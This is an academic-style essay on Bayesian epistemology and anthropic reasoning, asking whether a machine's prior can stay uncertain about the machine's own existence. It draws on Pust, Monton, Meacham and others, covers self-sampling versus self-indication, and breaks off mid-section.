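# Can an Agent's Prior Stay Ignorant of the Agent's Own Existence?

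## Priors, updating, and what ignorance of oneself could mean

Bayesian epistemology studies how strongly an agent ought to believe things and how the strength of those beliefs ought to change. An agent is anything that forms expectations about the world and acts on them, whether a person or a computer program. Its prior is the set of probabilities it assigns before considering any evidence. Most of a prior concerns things outside the agent, such as the weather, the laws of physics, and other people's habits. But the agent is part of the world too, and its prior may treat its own existence as certain, treat it as doubtful, or not address it. Whether a capable learner could keep a prior that leaves its own existence open while observing the world and improving itself is partly a question about probability and partly one about what the word "I" adds to a belief.

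It is odd to be unsure of one's own existence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* opens by ranking a few beliefs by confidence, with "I am alive" near the top, staying alive until the next conference talk lower, and the talk going well lower still. Bayesians represent these strengths of belief as numbers between 0 and 1, called credences.

### How evidence moves a prior

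In the example used throughout, a designer tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, she builds a machine, M, and switches it on; if it lands tails, she builds nothing. Before the toss, she writes M's prior into a file, which gives heads probability 1/2. Because M runs if and only if the coin lands heads, the file also gives probability 1/2 to the statement "M is running". Here, "what M believes" is shorthand for the probabilities that M's program computes and acts on.

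The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out two rules for credences that most Bayesians accept. First, credences must behave as probabilities, so none is negative and they add up to 1 over a complete list of mutually exclusive possibilities. Second, an agent must update on evidence by conditioning. The agent drops every possibility that conflicts with the evidence to zero and scales up the rest by a common factor until they again add up to 1. The resulting probabilities are called the posterior. Scaling by a common factor preserves ratios, so an agent who thought one surviving possibility twice as probable as another still thinks so afterwards.

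Bayes' rule is the formula for working out a posterior when the evidence fits several hypotheses to different degrees:

$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E)}$$

Here $P(H)$ is the prior probability of the hypothesis, and $P(E \mid H)$, the likelihood, is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. Suppose a neighbour knows about the designer's arrangement but not how the coin fell. At midnight she sees the laboratory lights on. She thinks the lights would be on with probability 0.9 if the designer had a new machine to watch, and 0.3 otherwise. The overall probability that the lights are on is then 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.6, and her posterior for heads is 0.45 / 0.6 = 0.75.

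If the lights had been equally probable on heads and on tails, seeing them would have left the neighbour's probability of heads at 1/2. If she walks in and finds M running, which cannot happen on tails, her probability of heads rises to 1. If she had started with a probability of 0, no evidence could have raised it, because the formula multiplies by the prior. It is harder to say whether M should reason as the neighbour does when it finds itself running, because M could never have found that it was not running.

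In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, Aaronson (2013) calls Bayes' rule, philosophy aside, an elementary mathematical fact about updating. The rule does not specify which prior an agent should start with. Subjective Bayesians allow any prior that obeys the probability rules. Objective Bayesians also require the prior to be unbiased, which roughly means that the agent spreads its credence evenly over certain possibilities unless it has a reason not to. Nobody needs to choose between these views for a fair coin, but the choice is unavoidable for a learner that might encounter anything at all.

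### The universal prior

The best-known candidate for such a learner is the universal prior, which, as Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, recount, grew out of a theory of inductive inference that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. Take a universal computer, one that can run any program, and feed it coin flips in place of a program. The universal prior of a string of data is the probability that the computer's output begins with that string. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) gives the formula, which in slightly changed notation is

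$$P_U(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

where $U$ is the universal computer, $x*$ stands for any output that starts with $x$, and $\ell(p)$ is the length of program $p$ in bits. Each extra bit halves a program's weight: a 10-bit program contributes about one part in a thousand, a 20-bit program about one in a million. Simple explanations therefore start with more weight, but no computable explanation starts with none. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) states the floor exactly: if a machine with a description of $\ell$ bits generates a string with some probability, the universal prior gives that string at least $2^{-\ell}$ times as much. No program can compute the universal prior exactly, though programs can approximate it ever more closely.

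The probabilities that the universal prior assigns depend on which universal computer one picks. *Realism about the external world* (McQueen and Müller, 2026) uses the same construction for a theory of what observers experience next, so it counts as predictions only the statistical claims that hold whichever computer one fixes at the start. Some people have proposed the universal prior as the one true prior for every intelligent being, but Aaronson doubts it. He argues that a predictor using the universal prior resembles a superintelligence that works out the right probabilities almost as fast as information allows, which is different from already knowing them.

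Its hypotheses are programs that print data. Some of these programs simulate whole worlds with machines in them, but the definition doesn't mark any part of the data as being about the machine making the predictions, and this omission is its most interesting feature for the present question.

### A prior does not change

The neighbour's arithmetic did not change her original 1/2. Conditioning takes one set of probabilities and some evidence and returns another set, leaving the first unchanged. Rathmanner and Hutter compare priors to the axioms of a deductive system, Bayes' rule to its rule of inference, and posteriors to its theorems. Proving a theorem does not change the axioms. So in one sense M's prior stays ignorant of M forever, by definition, whatever M discovers. The substantive question is whether M's later beliefs or choices can continue to reflect that ignorance.

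M also raises a difficulty that the neighbour does not, which is that M may never have *held* its prior. The neighbour was once really at 1/2 and then saw the lights. M came into being with its sensors on and perhaps with a good deal already in memory. Meacham, in *Ur-Priors, Conditionalization, and Ur-Prior Conditionalization*, points out that several popular accounts of evidence allow for subjects who come into existence with evidence already in hand. Such a subject has no earlier, evidence-free credences to update. The remedy he examines is the ur-prior, a hypothetical prior stripped of all evidence, including evidence the agent has always had. The rule is that an agent's credences at any time should equal

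$$cr(\cdot) = up(\cdot \mid E)$$

where $up$ is the ur-prior and $E$ is everything the agent has as evidence at that time.

What an ur-prior is remains an open question. Meacham considers whether it is the subject's actual initial credences, any function that stands in the right relation to the subject's credences and evidence over time, or a record of the subject's evidential standards, meaning what the subject takes various bodies of evidence to support. He favours a version of the last that includes further norms of rationality. The designer's file fits that reading well, because it can determine how M responds to evidence even if M never believed heads to degree 1/2.

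The two rules give different results when an agent forgets. In one of Meacham's cases, someone learns that a fair coin landed heads, becomes certain of it, and then loses the memory. Ordinary conditioning makes certainties permanent, so the person has to remain certain without any idea why. The ur-prior rule uses only the evidence the person still has, so their credence returns to about 1/2. Under this rule, forgetting is one way to return to the ignorance of a prior. For M to do so, it would have to lose all its evidence about the toss, which may include the fact that it is running at all.

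### Three ways to be ignorant of oneself

A prior is a list of numbers, and "ignorant of its own agent" can describe several quite different lists.

An agent might be less than certain of "I exist". This doubt is in the first person, which matters because an agent can have a belief about itself without realising that the belief is about itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) retells the standard example, from the philosopher John Perry. Perry follows a trail of sugar round a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack, until he realises that he is that shopper. He had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he stopped to see to his own cart only when he came to believe "I am making a mess". David Lewis gave a further example, in which two gods know every fact about which world they inhabit. One lives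 on the tallest mountain and the other on the coldest, and neither knows which of the two he is. Philosophers call the kind of belief the gods lack *de se*, or self-locating.

Or an agent might be uncertain of a third-person statement such as "M is running", which does not identify M as the agent itself. In the designer's file, this statement has probability 1/2.

M can be certain of either "I exist" or "M is running" without being certain of the other. M could read in the laboratory's log that the designer switched on a machine called M at nine o'clock, and become sure that M is running without realising that it is M. It would then be in Perry's position. Or M could have no log, be sure of "I exist", and still give 1/2 to "M is running" because it does not know that this is its name. David Kaplan's logic of indexicals (words such as "I", "here" and "now", whose reference shifts with the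 speaker) formalises this contrast. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that "I exist" is true in every context in that logic because Kaplan stipulates that the agent of a context exists in the world of that context. Yet what the sentence expresses when M produces it is only contingently true, since M would not have existed had the coin landed tails. A stipulation in a formal logic does not by itself determine how confident a rational agent must be, so the possibility of doubting "I exist" needs a separate argument.

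Researchers still disagree about how wide the gap between the two sorts of belief is. McQueen and Müller take opposing sides in their joint paper. One holds that a full third-person description of a universe can leave open what an observer in it should expect next, for instance if the universe is so large that random fluctuations produce copies of that observer. The other is a realist about the external world and rejects the theory built on this idea.

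Lastly, an agent might have no representation of itself at all. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) describe a video-game player, Alexei, who sees the game only through a screen and affects it only through a controller. Alexei can consider every game he might be playing without thinking about himself, because he is not in any of them. His mathematical counterpart is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised learner, which starts from the universal prior over environments and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. AIXI's hypotheses are about an environment that it acts on from outside, so it is neither certain nor uncertain that it exists. Demski and Garrabrant contrast Alexei with Emmy, who is inside the world she acts on, is made of the same parts as the rest of it, and can change those parts.

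A prior can leave out M's existence altogether, give it a probability of zero, or give it even odds, as the designer's file does. Meacham's discussion of new theories shows how the first two differ. Someone is certain that either theory T or theory U explains a phenomenon, and then hears of a rival, V. If her credence in V was zero, conditioning will keep it there. But on another account, V was never among the possibilities she had credences about, so she had no credence in it and needs a rule besides conditioning to add it.

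### Two jobs for a prior

So far the prior has served only as the starting point for belief. M conditions the prior on its observations and uses the posterior to decide what to do. If M's evidence establishes that the coin landed heads, M stops using the tails half of the file in its reasoning.

A prior can also be used to judge policies. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every possible observation, and we can score it in advance by averaging its results over the possibilities in the prior. Suppose the designer is choosing between two policies for M. The ambitious policy needs extra hardware, which she must rent before the toss. It yields 10 if the coin lands heads and loses the 4 in rent if it lands tails. The modest policy yields 8 on heads and 0 on tails. Under the prior, the ambitious policy scores 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 4 = 3 and the modest one scores 0.5 × 8 = 4, so the modest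 policy is better. An agent already certain of heads would compare 10 with 8 and prefer the ambitious one.

Both calculations are correct and use the same file, but they differ in whether the tails case still counts once M is running. An updateless agent picks the policy its prior rates best and follows it whatever it later observes, so it still counts the tails case. It need not be mistaken about anything to do this, because it can be certain that it is running and still act on a score in which its running had probability 1/2.

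The kinds of ignorance and the two jobs therefore combine in several ways, and some combinations may work better than others. For belief, it is open whether a rational agent can be less than certain of "I exist". It is also open whether M's credence in "M is running", and with it M's credence in heads, can stay near 1/2 once M is running, and how much M would infer about the designer. For an agent like Alexei, the question is whether a world-model with no entry for the agent can keep predicting well when the agent's own actions and hardware affect what it sees. For policy, the main case is third-person uncertainty. The questions there are whether M has good reason to keep choosing by the 1/2 after learning that it is running, and whether it would still do so after rewriting its own program. First-person doubt seems to matter less for policy, since the designer's calculations contain no "I".

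## Whether a rational agent can doubt that it exists

Doubting one's own existence looks self-defeating, because somebody has to be there to do the doubting. Pust (2007), in *Cartesian Knowledge and Confirmation*, turns this thought of Descartes's into an argument about probability. He concludes that a rational agent is certain of "I exist" in every situation it could be in, and that its existence can therefore never be evidence, for that agent, of anything else. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

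1. E is evidence for H, given background knowledge K, if and only if $P(H \mid E \wedge K) > P(H \mid K)$.
2. The probabilities in this definition are epistemic, meaning degrees of belief that it would be rational to have.
3. Epistemic probabilities are relative to an epistemic situation, which is roughly everything a thinker knows at a given time.
4. "I exist" has an epistemic probability of 1 for a thinker in every epistemic situation that thinker could occupy.
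5. So "I exist" cannot be evidence for that thinker.

Pust uses a burglary to illustrate the role of the epistemic situation. Ted's fingerprints on the safe are evidence that he is the burglar if he is a former employee with burglary convictions, but they are little evidence if he is the night manager, who opens the safe as part of his job.

The conclusion follows because a statement that already has probability 1 rules out no remaining possibilities, so learning it doesn't change the probability of H. Pust says the same of "I am conscious" and of anything a thinker can deduce from these statements by reflection alone, such as "something exists".

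A critic could deny that "I exist" always has probability 1, or deny that evidence concerns epistemic probabilities. Pust grants that one could also reject his definition of evidence, but he thinks that would mean giving up the ordinary idea that evidence makes it rational to be more confident.

### A bet that cannot pay

The standard probability rules don't obviously require certainty about one's own existence. They require a probability of 1 for logical truths, and "I exist" is not usually thought to be one. So a subjective Bayesian could say that an agent with a credence of 0.9 in "I exist" has broken no rule. Pust first responds that a theory of rational belief that allows this is a poor theory. He also argues from the subjectivists' own premises.

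Subjectivists often defend the probability rules with a Dutch book argument. A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent considers fair but that together lose money however things turn out. Suppose M, the designer's machine, gives "I exist" a probability of 0.9. M should then regard 10 cents as a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if M does not exist. But M can buy the ticket only if it exists, so it loses 10 cents every time.

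A guaranteed loss does not always show that the bettor is irrational. Many philosophers hold that water is necessarily H₂O, so anyone who bets against it is bound to lose, yet a person who has never studied chemistry can reasonably doubt it. Pust borrows a test from the philosopher David Christensen, who asks whether someone could work out *a priori*, without investigating the world, how to exploit the agent's odds. A bookmaker needs some chemistry to exploit the bet on water, but needs to know only that M exists to exploit M. Pust admits that M's existence is a contingent fact, but it seems fair to allow the bookmaker to know it, because in the usual version of the argument the bookmaker knows the customer's credences and therefore knows that the customer exists.

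Pust adds in a footnote that accuracy supports the same conclusion. If an agent should bring its credences as close to the truth as it can, its credence in "I exist" should be 1, because any lower credence is further from the truth.

### Certain, though it might have been false

M could be certain that it exists without looking into the matter, even though it might never have existed. Thomas (2021), in *Doomsday and Objective Chance*, describes a similar case that doesn't involve selves. Suzy is about to toss a fair coin, and she names whichever side will come up "Topper". She is certain that Topper will come up, because that is how she chose the name. But Topper is either heads or tails, and each side has a chance of 1/2, so she makes no mistake in having credence 1 in an outcome whose chance is 1/2.

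Thomas's second case uses words such as "I" and "this". A coin toss assigns the twins Carlos and Ramon to two dark sheds, one in each. Both then lose part of their memories, so neither knows which twin he is or which shed he is in. Carlos is still certain that he is in *this* shed, although he had only a 1/2 chance of ending up there.

"I exist" seems to work the same way, since nobody can think it falsely, even though the thinker might never have been born or built. The designer can assign probability 1/2 to "M is running" while M is certain of "I exist" without the two disagreeing, because her probability describes how the toss might have gone, while M's certainty describes what M can rule out.

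Philosophers disagree on whether to call this knowledge a priori. Pust notes that it doesn't seem to depend on experience, but it doesn't seem to come from whatever justifies our belief in mathematics either. Thomas says only that it is "not unreasonable" to treat one's existence as a priori. Both conclude that one's existence, if a priori, carries no evidential weight for oneself.

### Surviving a firing squad

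A story from the philosopher John Leslie seems to show that existence can be evidence after all. In Richard Swinburne's version, twelve marksmen each fire twelve rounds at a prisoner, and all 144 shots miss. The prisoner says this needs no explanation, since if they had hit him he would not be there to notice. His remark is absurd, because he has excellent reason to suspect that the marksmen meant to miss.

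Pust agrees that the prisoner has evidence, but he denies that the evidence is "I exist". The prisoner knows that no bullet hit him. Even if he lost all sensation at the moment of the volley, he could still know that he exists *after the squad has fired*. His continued existence can be evidence because, before the volley, he was certain that he existed but unsure whether he would go on existing.

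This diagnosis seems right, and it applies to M. If M knows at eleven that the power may fail at noon, and finds itself running at five past twelve, it has learned something about the power supply. But when M first starts up, it has no earlier state of uncertainty to compare with. The designer's coin decides whether M ever starts at all, so the prisoner's case does not settle what M should conclude from its first start.

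Leslie meant the story as an analogy for a larger argument. The constants of physics appear to lie within narrow ranges that permit life, and some philosophers take this "fine-tuning" as evidence for God. As Monton (2006), in *God, Fine-Tuning, and the Problem of Old Evidence*, recounts, Elliott Sober objects that the argument overlooks a selection effect. Write L for "the universe permits life" and G for "God exists". Once we take our own existence into account,

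$$P(L \mid G \wedge \text{we exist}) = P(L \mid \neg G \wedge \text{we exist}) = 1$$

so L is equally probable either way and favours neither hypothesis. Sober nevertheless thinks that the prisoner should suspect the marksmen. He says that we have data on how people behave with rifles and none on how universes come about.

### Taking old evidence away

Monton replies that Sober's objection would also rule out evidence that scientists accept. Astronomers had long known that the point where Mercury comes closest to the Sun shifts by about 5,600 seconds of arc a century, and physicists counted this in favour of general relativity when Einstein proposed it. But if they were already certain of the shift, conditioning on it could not have raised the probability of anything. Philosophers call this the problem of old evidence and credit Clark Glymour with first formulating it in 1980.

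Monton points out that an ideal reasoner would not face the problem of old evidence in Mercury's case, because it would have had general relativity in mind from birth and would have raised the theory's probability when it learned about Mercury's orbit. This works only for evidence the reasoner learns after it has begun reasoning, which excludes "I exist".

Howson maintains that classical Bayesian theory has a straightforward solution to the problem. Most attempted solutions remove the known fact, calculate how probable the theory would be without it, and then put the fact back. It is hard to say what removing the fact means. Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2026), in *Probabilistic inference in very large universes*, suggest going back to just before the discovery, asking which priors would have been reasonable then, and updating from there. One can do that for Mercury, but not for M's own existence,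 because M's history contains no moment before M existed.

Monton uses a counterfactual method instead, which Howson and others developed. Suppose that you do not fully believe E, and revise all your other probabilities to fit. Call the result $P^*$. Once you have noticed the connection between E and H, your new probability for H should be

$$P_{\text{new}}(H) = P^*(H \mid E)$$

Monton calls $P^*$ an ur-probability function. It is less drastic than a full ur-prior, because it lacks only E and whatever depends on E.

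He uses a story about a box to argue that such facts should count as evidence. God tells you that a box holds either a black or a white ball, and you give each colour a probability of 0.5. God then explains that he drew a whole number from 1 to 20. If the number was from 1 to 9, he made a universe that cannot support life and put a black ball in the box. If it was 10, he made such a universe and put in a white ball. If it was from 11 to 19, he made a universe that can support life and put in a white ball, and if it was 20, he made one and put in a black ball. Since your universe supports life, you can infer that the number was at least 11. Nine of those ten numbers go with a white ball, so your probability for white should rise to 0.9. You were already certain that the universe permits life, yet that fact seems to be part of your evidence.

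Monton admits that the right ur-probabilities can be hard to work out, above all for an agent that has to suppose it doesn't fully believe in its own existence. Philosophers haven't settled whether the agent should imagine never having believed the fact it is setting aside or having forgotten it. Setting aside one belief also means setting aside others. For example, many Christians believe in God partly because of the Bible's accounts of Jesus. Jesus could not have lived in a universe without life, so anyone who sets aside the fact that the universe permits life must also set aside those accounts.

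Whether someone finds fine-tuning informative can depend on what knowledge they imagine starting with. Someone who imagines knowing the laws of physics but not the constants will find it informative, while someone who imagines knowing which particles there are but not the laws will not. Monton finds no rational requirement to prefer either starting point.

M would have the same trouble in a worse form, since nearly everything it knows came through its own sensors. Azhar and colleagues repeat an example from the literature that shows how arbitrary the result can be. A knowledge base might contain "E" and "if E, then B", or "E" and "B". The two are logically equivalent, but if one deletes E, only the second still contains B. If E is "I exist" and B is "the coin landed heads", then whether deleting E also restores M's ignorance about the coin would depend on how M happened to store what it knows.

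Pust's more basic objection is that no rational agent could fail to know that it exists, whereas a physicist could have failed to know about Mercury. For "I exist", the function $P^*$ therefore describes a state of mind that nobody could be in. In *Probabilistic Arguments for Multiple Universes*, Draper, Draper and Pust (2007) find the underlying principle plausible: a fact is evidence for someone only if that person *could* have been unsure of it. They reject the stronger requirement that the person be unsure of it *now*, because the Mercury case refutes it.

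They also argue that stories like Monton's can do without existence as evidence. In their version God draws a number from 0 to 100 and puts a black ball in the box for 0 or 1, and a white ball otherwise. The probability of white is therefore 99/101. God then tells his listener that he would not have created her if the number had been 0, and the probability rises to 99/100. She knew all along that she existed. What she learned was *which* number would have prevented her existence, and if one treats that as the evidence, Bayes' rule gives the right answer:

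$$\frac{99}{101} \times \frac{1/100}{1/101} = \frac{99}{100}$$

Suppose M starts up certain that it exists but unaware that its existence depended on a coin toss, and gives heads a probability of 1/2. It then reads a note from its designer, addressed to it, saying that she would switch it on only if the coin landed heads. M's probability for heads rises to 1. Monton would say that the note and M's existence are evidence together, while Draper and colleagues would say that the note is the evidence and M's existence is background. M ends up equally sure about the coin either way. So even if Pust is right that existence is never evidence, this does not let M stay ignorant of how it came to exist. If M has less complete information, what it should believe depends on which rule for updating on one's existence is correct.

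### Probabilities that are nobody's beliefs

Monton's method might survive Pust's objection if $P^*$ did not have to be anyone's state of mind. Some Bayesians, including the philosophers James Hawthorne and Marc Lange, already give each agent two sets of probabilities. One set records how confident the agent is at a given time and changes as the agent learns. The other records how strongly statements support each other. Learning evidence E makes the agent certain of E but does not change the degrees of support, so E can still support a hypothesis H. On this view, "I exist" might have a support probability below 1 even though no agent could doubt it.

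Pust finds this approach very plausible for ordinary old evidence, but thinks it fails for "I exist". If a rational agent could have the support probabilities as its degrees of belief, then his earlier arguments apply and the probability of "I exist" must be 1. If no rational agent could have them, they lose their connection with evidence, because we call E evidence for H when knowing E would make it rational to be more confident of H than one would be without knowing E. Hawthorne asks a rational agent to match its confidence to the support that its total evidence provides. An agent can do that for the support H has given the agent's existence, but it can never be in a position to do so for the support H has without that evidence.

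This shows that such a probability does not measure evidence in Pust's sense, but not that it is incoherent or has no other use. In *Multiple Universes and Self-Locating Evidence*, Isaacs, John Hawthorne and Russell (2021) use ur-priors that leave open whether there is life or whether there are any agents. They accept that these cannot be credences anyone once had, since it is hard to make sense of even an idealised agent with so little evidence. They treat ur-priors as a record of evidential support, and suggest physical chances as a natural model.

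For most of their paper, Isaacs and colleagues assign ur-priors only to general statements about the world, such as "there are many universes". They introduce first-person statements later, through separate updating rules. Their ur-priors can therefore leave it uncertain whether agents exist without assigning any probability to "I exist", so Pust's argument about the first-person belief does not apply to them.

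### Programs that nobody runs

In the cases so far, whoever considered "I exist" did exist. Now suppose the designer has written M's whole program before the toss. If the coin lands tails, she never runs it, but if she did, it would compute "I exist" with full confidence, just as it does on heads.

Benja Fallenstein, who has written on decision theory, uses the term "l-zombie" for a mind that would think and feel if somebody ran its program, but whose program nobody ever runs. The "l" stands for "logical", and the name adapts the philosophers' zombie, a being that behaves just like a person but has no conscious experience. Fallenstein suspects that there are no l-zombies, because the universe may be so large that every possible human mind exists somewhere in it. But if the universe is small, l-zombies vastly outnumber the minds that exist.

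Each of those programs would go through the same steps as a real person and conclude "I think, therefore I am". If that conclusion is nearly always false, it is hard to see what entitles a real person to trust the steps that lead to it. But someone who refused to infer anything from their own experience would have to conclude that they are almost certainly an l-zombie.

Fallenstein tries to resolve this by supposing that every possible mind still concludes that it exists. The real people are right. The l-zombies would be wrong, but no one ever has their thoughts, so everyone who actually draws the conclusion is right.

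A blunter answer is that l-zombies do not conclude anything. A calculator that nobody ever switches on never displays the sum of 6 and 9, however sure we are of what it would display. To call an l-zombie mistaken, one has to combine its statement from an imagined world where the program runs with its non-existence in a world where the program doesn't run. No false statement occurs in either world. A defender of the problem can correctly reply that a program, considered as a mathematical function, has an output whether or not anyone runs it, just as pi has digits that nobody has calculated. But an output in this sense is not yet anyone's belief.

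The designer can work out how much depends on this. Before the toss, she chooses the credence $x$ that M's program will give to "I exist", here taken to mean "I am actually running". She scores it by its squared distance from the truth, so that lower is better. On heads the statement is true and the score is $(1-x)^2$. If she counts only beliefs that somebody holds, tails adds nothing, and the expected score is

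$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1-x)^2$$

which is lowest at $x = 1$. If she also counts what the program would have output on tails, the expected score is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1-x)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}x^2$$

which is lowest at $x = 1/2$. So a designer who has no idea whether M will ever run should still make it certain that it exists, unless she cares about the accuracy of beliefs that nobody will have. It is hard to see why she should. The output of an unrun program can matter to what M should *do*, if someone predicts that output and acts on the prediction, but that is a question about decisions.

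### A prior that somebody else writes

The designer's probability of 1/2 for "M is running" is consistent with Pust's premise, which concerns a thinker's certainty about its own existence. When she writes the file, the designer is certain that she exists but unsure whether M will. She can pay 50 cents for a ticket that returns a dollar if M never runs, and she can collect if the coin lands tails, so nobody can make a Dutch book against her.

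Thomas makes a related point about the familiar thought experiment of asking what an angel in heaven would find plausible before looking out to see how the universe is going. The angel knows where he is, so his opinions are not those of a thinker who knows nothing about itself. The designer's 1/2 is likewise an ordinary opinion about somebody else. Once M is running, it can keep the number as a record of what the chance was, just as Suzy can remember that Topper had a chance of 1/2 while certain that Topper came up.

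Things are different if she writes 1/2 next to the sentence "I exist". While the file sits on her desk, M does not exist, so the number is not M's belief. If M starts up and adopts the number, it will accept the losing bet. If M instead conditions on what it knows at startup, the number immediately goes to 1. So 1/2 is never a reasonable degree of belief for M to have in "I exist".

Leaving "I exist" out of the prior altogether is easier to defend. Draper and colleagues say in a note that rationality could permit uncertainty about one's own existence only if the thinker could not grasp "I exist", in which case the statement would have no probability at all. This describes Alexei, the player in Demski and Garrabrant's example, who considers every possible game from outside the screen. His prior contains no statements about himself, so a bookmaker has no odds to exploit.

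The designer might also try to write a prior over points of view, such as "I am M, and it is noon", instead of over whole worlds. Schwarz explains in *The tyranny of the objective* that the designer would then have to decide whether the prior may give any probability to uninhabited points, where nobody has a view. If it may not, the prior cannot match the chances. In Schwarz's example, a single universe has a chance $p$ of containing an observer, but a prior restricted to inhabited points has to give the presence of an observer a probability of 1, whatever $p$ is.

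If the designer includes only points of view that M could have, the file leaves out tails, where M has no point of view, and gives heads a probability of 1 before she has tossed the coin. To keep the probability at 1/2, she must add an empty point that stands for M's absence. Schwarz calls the choice "somewhat arcane", because any evidence at all immediately rules out the uninhabited points. That is right for M's beliefs, since M has evidence from the moment it starts. The choice matters more when the designer uses the file to compare policies, because she then has to count what happens on tails, when M is absent.

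## What an agent's existence tells it about its origin

In the designer's original plan, M can exist only if the coin lands heads. Suppose she changes the plan so that she builds one machine if the coin lands heads and a hundred if it lands tails. The machines run the same program in identical sealed rooms, so none can tell which it is or how many others there are. M starts up knowing the plan and has to decide how probable tails is. Even if Pust is right that M's existence is not evidence, the file's 1/2 is not obviously the right credence. At least one machine would face this question either way, but tails produces a hundred times as many.

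### Two ways to count

Philosophers have two main views on what an agent should infer from its own existence. According to the self-sampling assumption, an agent should reason as if it were picked at random from all the observers that exist. According to the self-indication assumption, an agent should treat its existence as evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist.

Isaacs and colleagues turn both into exact rules by assigning probabilities to centres. A centre is a person (or here a machine) at a time in a possible world, such as "machine 37, at noon, in the world where the coin landed tails". A centre is live if it fits the agent's evidence and dead otherwise. For simplicity, each machine contributes one centre.

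Under self-sampling, M divides each world's prior probability evenly among its centres, sets the dead centres to zero, and scales up the rest. The single heads centre gets 1/2 and each of the hundred tails centres gets 1/200. M's evidence fits all of these centres, so the probability of tails stays at 1/2.

Under self-indication, M gives each centre the full probability of its world, then scales these values so that they sum to 1. Each of the 101 centres starts with 1/2 and ends with 1/101. Since 100 of them are in the tails world, tails gets 100/101.

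In the original example, both rules make M certain of heads, because the tails world contains no centres. Under both rules, then, M's existence excludes worlds without agents. The rules differ on whether it also raises the probability of a world with many agents relative to a world with few.

The disagreement persists if M learns more. Suppose M finds that it is in room 1, the room the designer would have used on heads. Dorr and Arntzenius (2016), in *Self-locating Priors and Cosmological Measures*, work through a case like this, which they take from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. For self-sampling, the result is

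$$P(\text{tails} \mid \text{room 1}) = \frac{\frac{1}{2} \times \frac{1}{100}}{\frac{1}{2} \times \frac{1}{100} + \frac{1}{2} \times 1} = \frac{1}{101}$$

| Rule | Tails, on starting up | Tails, after learning "I am in room 1" |
|---|---|---|
| Self-sampling | 1/2 | 1/101 |
| Self-indication | 100/101 | 1/2 |
| Compartmentalized conditionalization | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The last rule treats "I am in room 1" as if it meant only "someone is in room 1", which was certain whether the coin landed heads or tails. Dorr and Arntzenius find the rule's pair of answers hard to take seriously, since being in room 1 looks like strong evidence for heads. Isaacs and colleagues give a simpler counterexample. Three people each see a red or green light, and one of them sees red if the coin lands heads, while two do if it lands tails. Anyone who sees red should favour tails by two to one, even though it was already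 certain that someone would see red.

### A prior that includes not existing

M could also use ordinary conditioning if its ur-prior were self-locating, meaning that it already gave probabilities to centres. Isaacs and colleagues build such an ur-prior by adding a "null centre" to each world, which represents the possibility that one is not an agent there. The null centre serves the same purpose as the empty point that the designer needed in Schwarz's discussion.

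A self-sampling ur-prior gives the null centre zero probability in any world that has agents, so "I exist" has probability 1 given "someone exists". A self-indication ur-prior gives each agent's centre $1/N$ of its world's probability, where $N$ is the largest number of agents' centres in any world, and gives the null centre the rest. Here $N$ is 100, so on heads M's one centre gets 1/100 of the world's probability and the null centre gets 99/100, while on tails the null centre gets nothing. The ur-prior probability of "I exist" is therefore 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 = 0.505, and conditioning on "I exist" gives tails a probability of 0.5 / 0.505, which is again 100/101.

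Self-indication, in this form, therefore relies on an ur-prior with roughly even odds on M's existence, though M itself never doubts that it exists. Dogramaci, Goldstein and colleagues show in *Indifference and Bias in Self-Locating Probability* that even the ur-prior doesn't need this doubt. One can condition the self-indication ur-prior on "I exist" and use the result as the new starting point. The new ur-prior gives M's existence probability 1 and leads to the same answers later on, but it is biased towards crowded worlds, giving tails 100/101 before M has any evidence.

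Dorr and Arntzenius think that anyone who likes self-indication should make that trade. If the probability of "I exist" had to grow a hundredfold whenever the number of agents did, it would eventually exceed 1. The recipe with $N$ avoids this only because it assumes a maximum population.

### What each rule costs

Self-indication can settle questions that seem to need investigation. If M knows only that the designer built either one machine or a trillion, and starts with even odds, it becomes almost certain that the designer built a trillion, without looking outside its room. Philosophers call this the presumptuous philosopher problem. Dorr and Arntzenius object that the same reasoning would make us confident today that intelligent life evolves easily, when we have little idea whether it does.

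The self-sampling answer depends on who counts as an observer. The answer of 1/2 came from counting only the machines. If M also counts the designer, one of the two observers is a machine if the coin lands heads, and 100 of the 101 are machines if it lands tails. M knows it is a machine, so its probability for tails rises to about 2/3. With a million bystanders it rises to 0.99, so in a heavily populated world self-sampling gives nearly the same answer as self-indication.

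Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026) argue in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* that the choice of observers makes no difference to substantive conclusions as long as the group is large enough for the question. They defend a form of self-sampling in which nobody has to draw lots. A professor who writes a program to analyse its user's memories, in a world of $N$ observers, cannot predict which of them will use it. M's designer is in much the same position when she writes a single file for every machine.

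The rule also gives implausible answers about coins that nobody has tossed yet. Suppose the designer always builds machine 1 on Monday, tosses a fair coin that night, and builds the other 99 on Tuesday if it lands tails. Each machine runs for a day. M learns that it is machine 1 and that today is Monday. If the machines are the only observers, self-sampling gives M a credence of 100/101 that the coin will land heads that night, while self-indication gives 1/2.

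Dogramaci and colleagues prove that an ur-prior must treat "I exist" as more informative than "someone exists" if it gives every centre some probability, gives heads on a fair coin toss a probability of 1/2, and still gives heads on a future toss 1/2 once the agent knows what day it is. This seems the best reason to think that M's own existence carries information, though the case against self-sampling is weaker in a large population, where the bystanders bring the probability it yields back close to 1/2.

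### A machine found and a machine delivered

Stuart Armstrong argues that self-indication is ordinary updating as long as nobody has a duplicate. Suppose a traveller takes one of two forest roads, comes out alive, and then learns that one road was booby-trapped. He concludes that it must have been the road he didn't take. He would reason the same way if he learned that one road had been blocked or painted pink.

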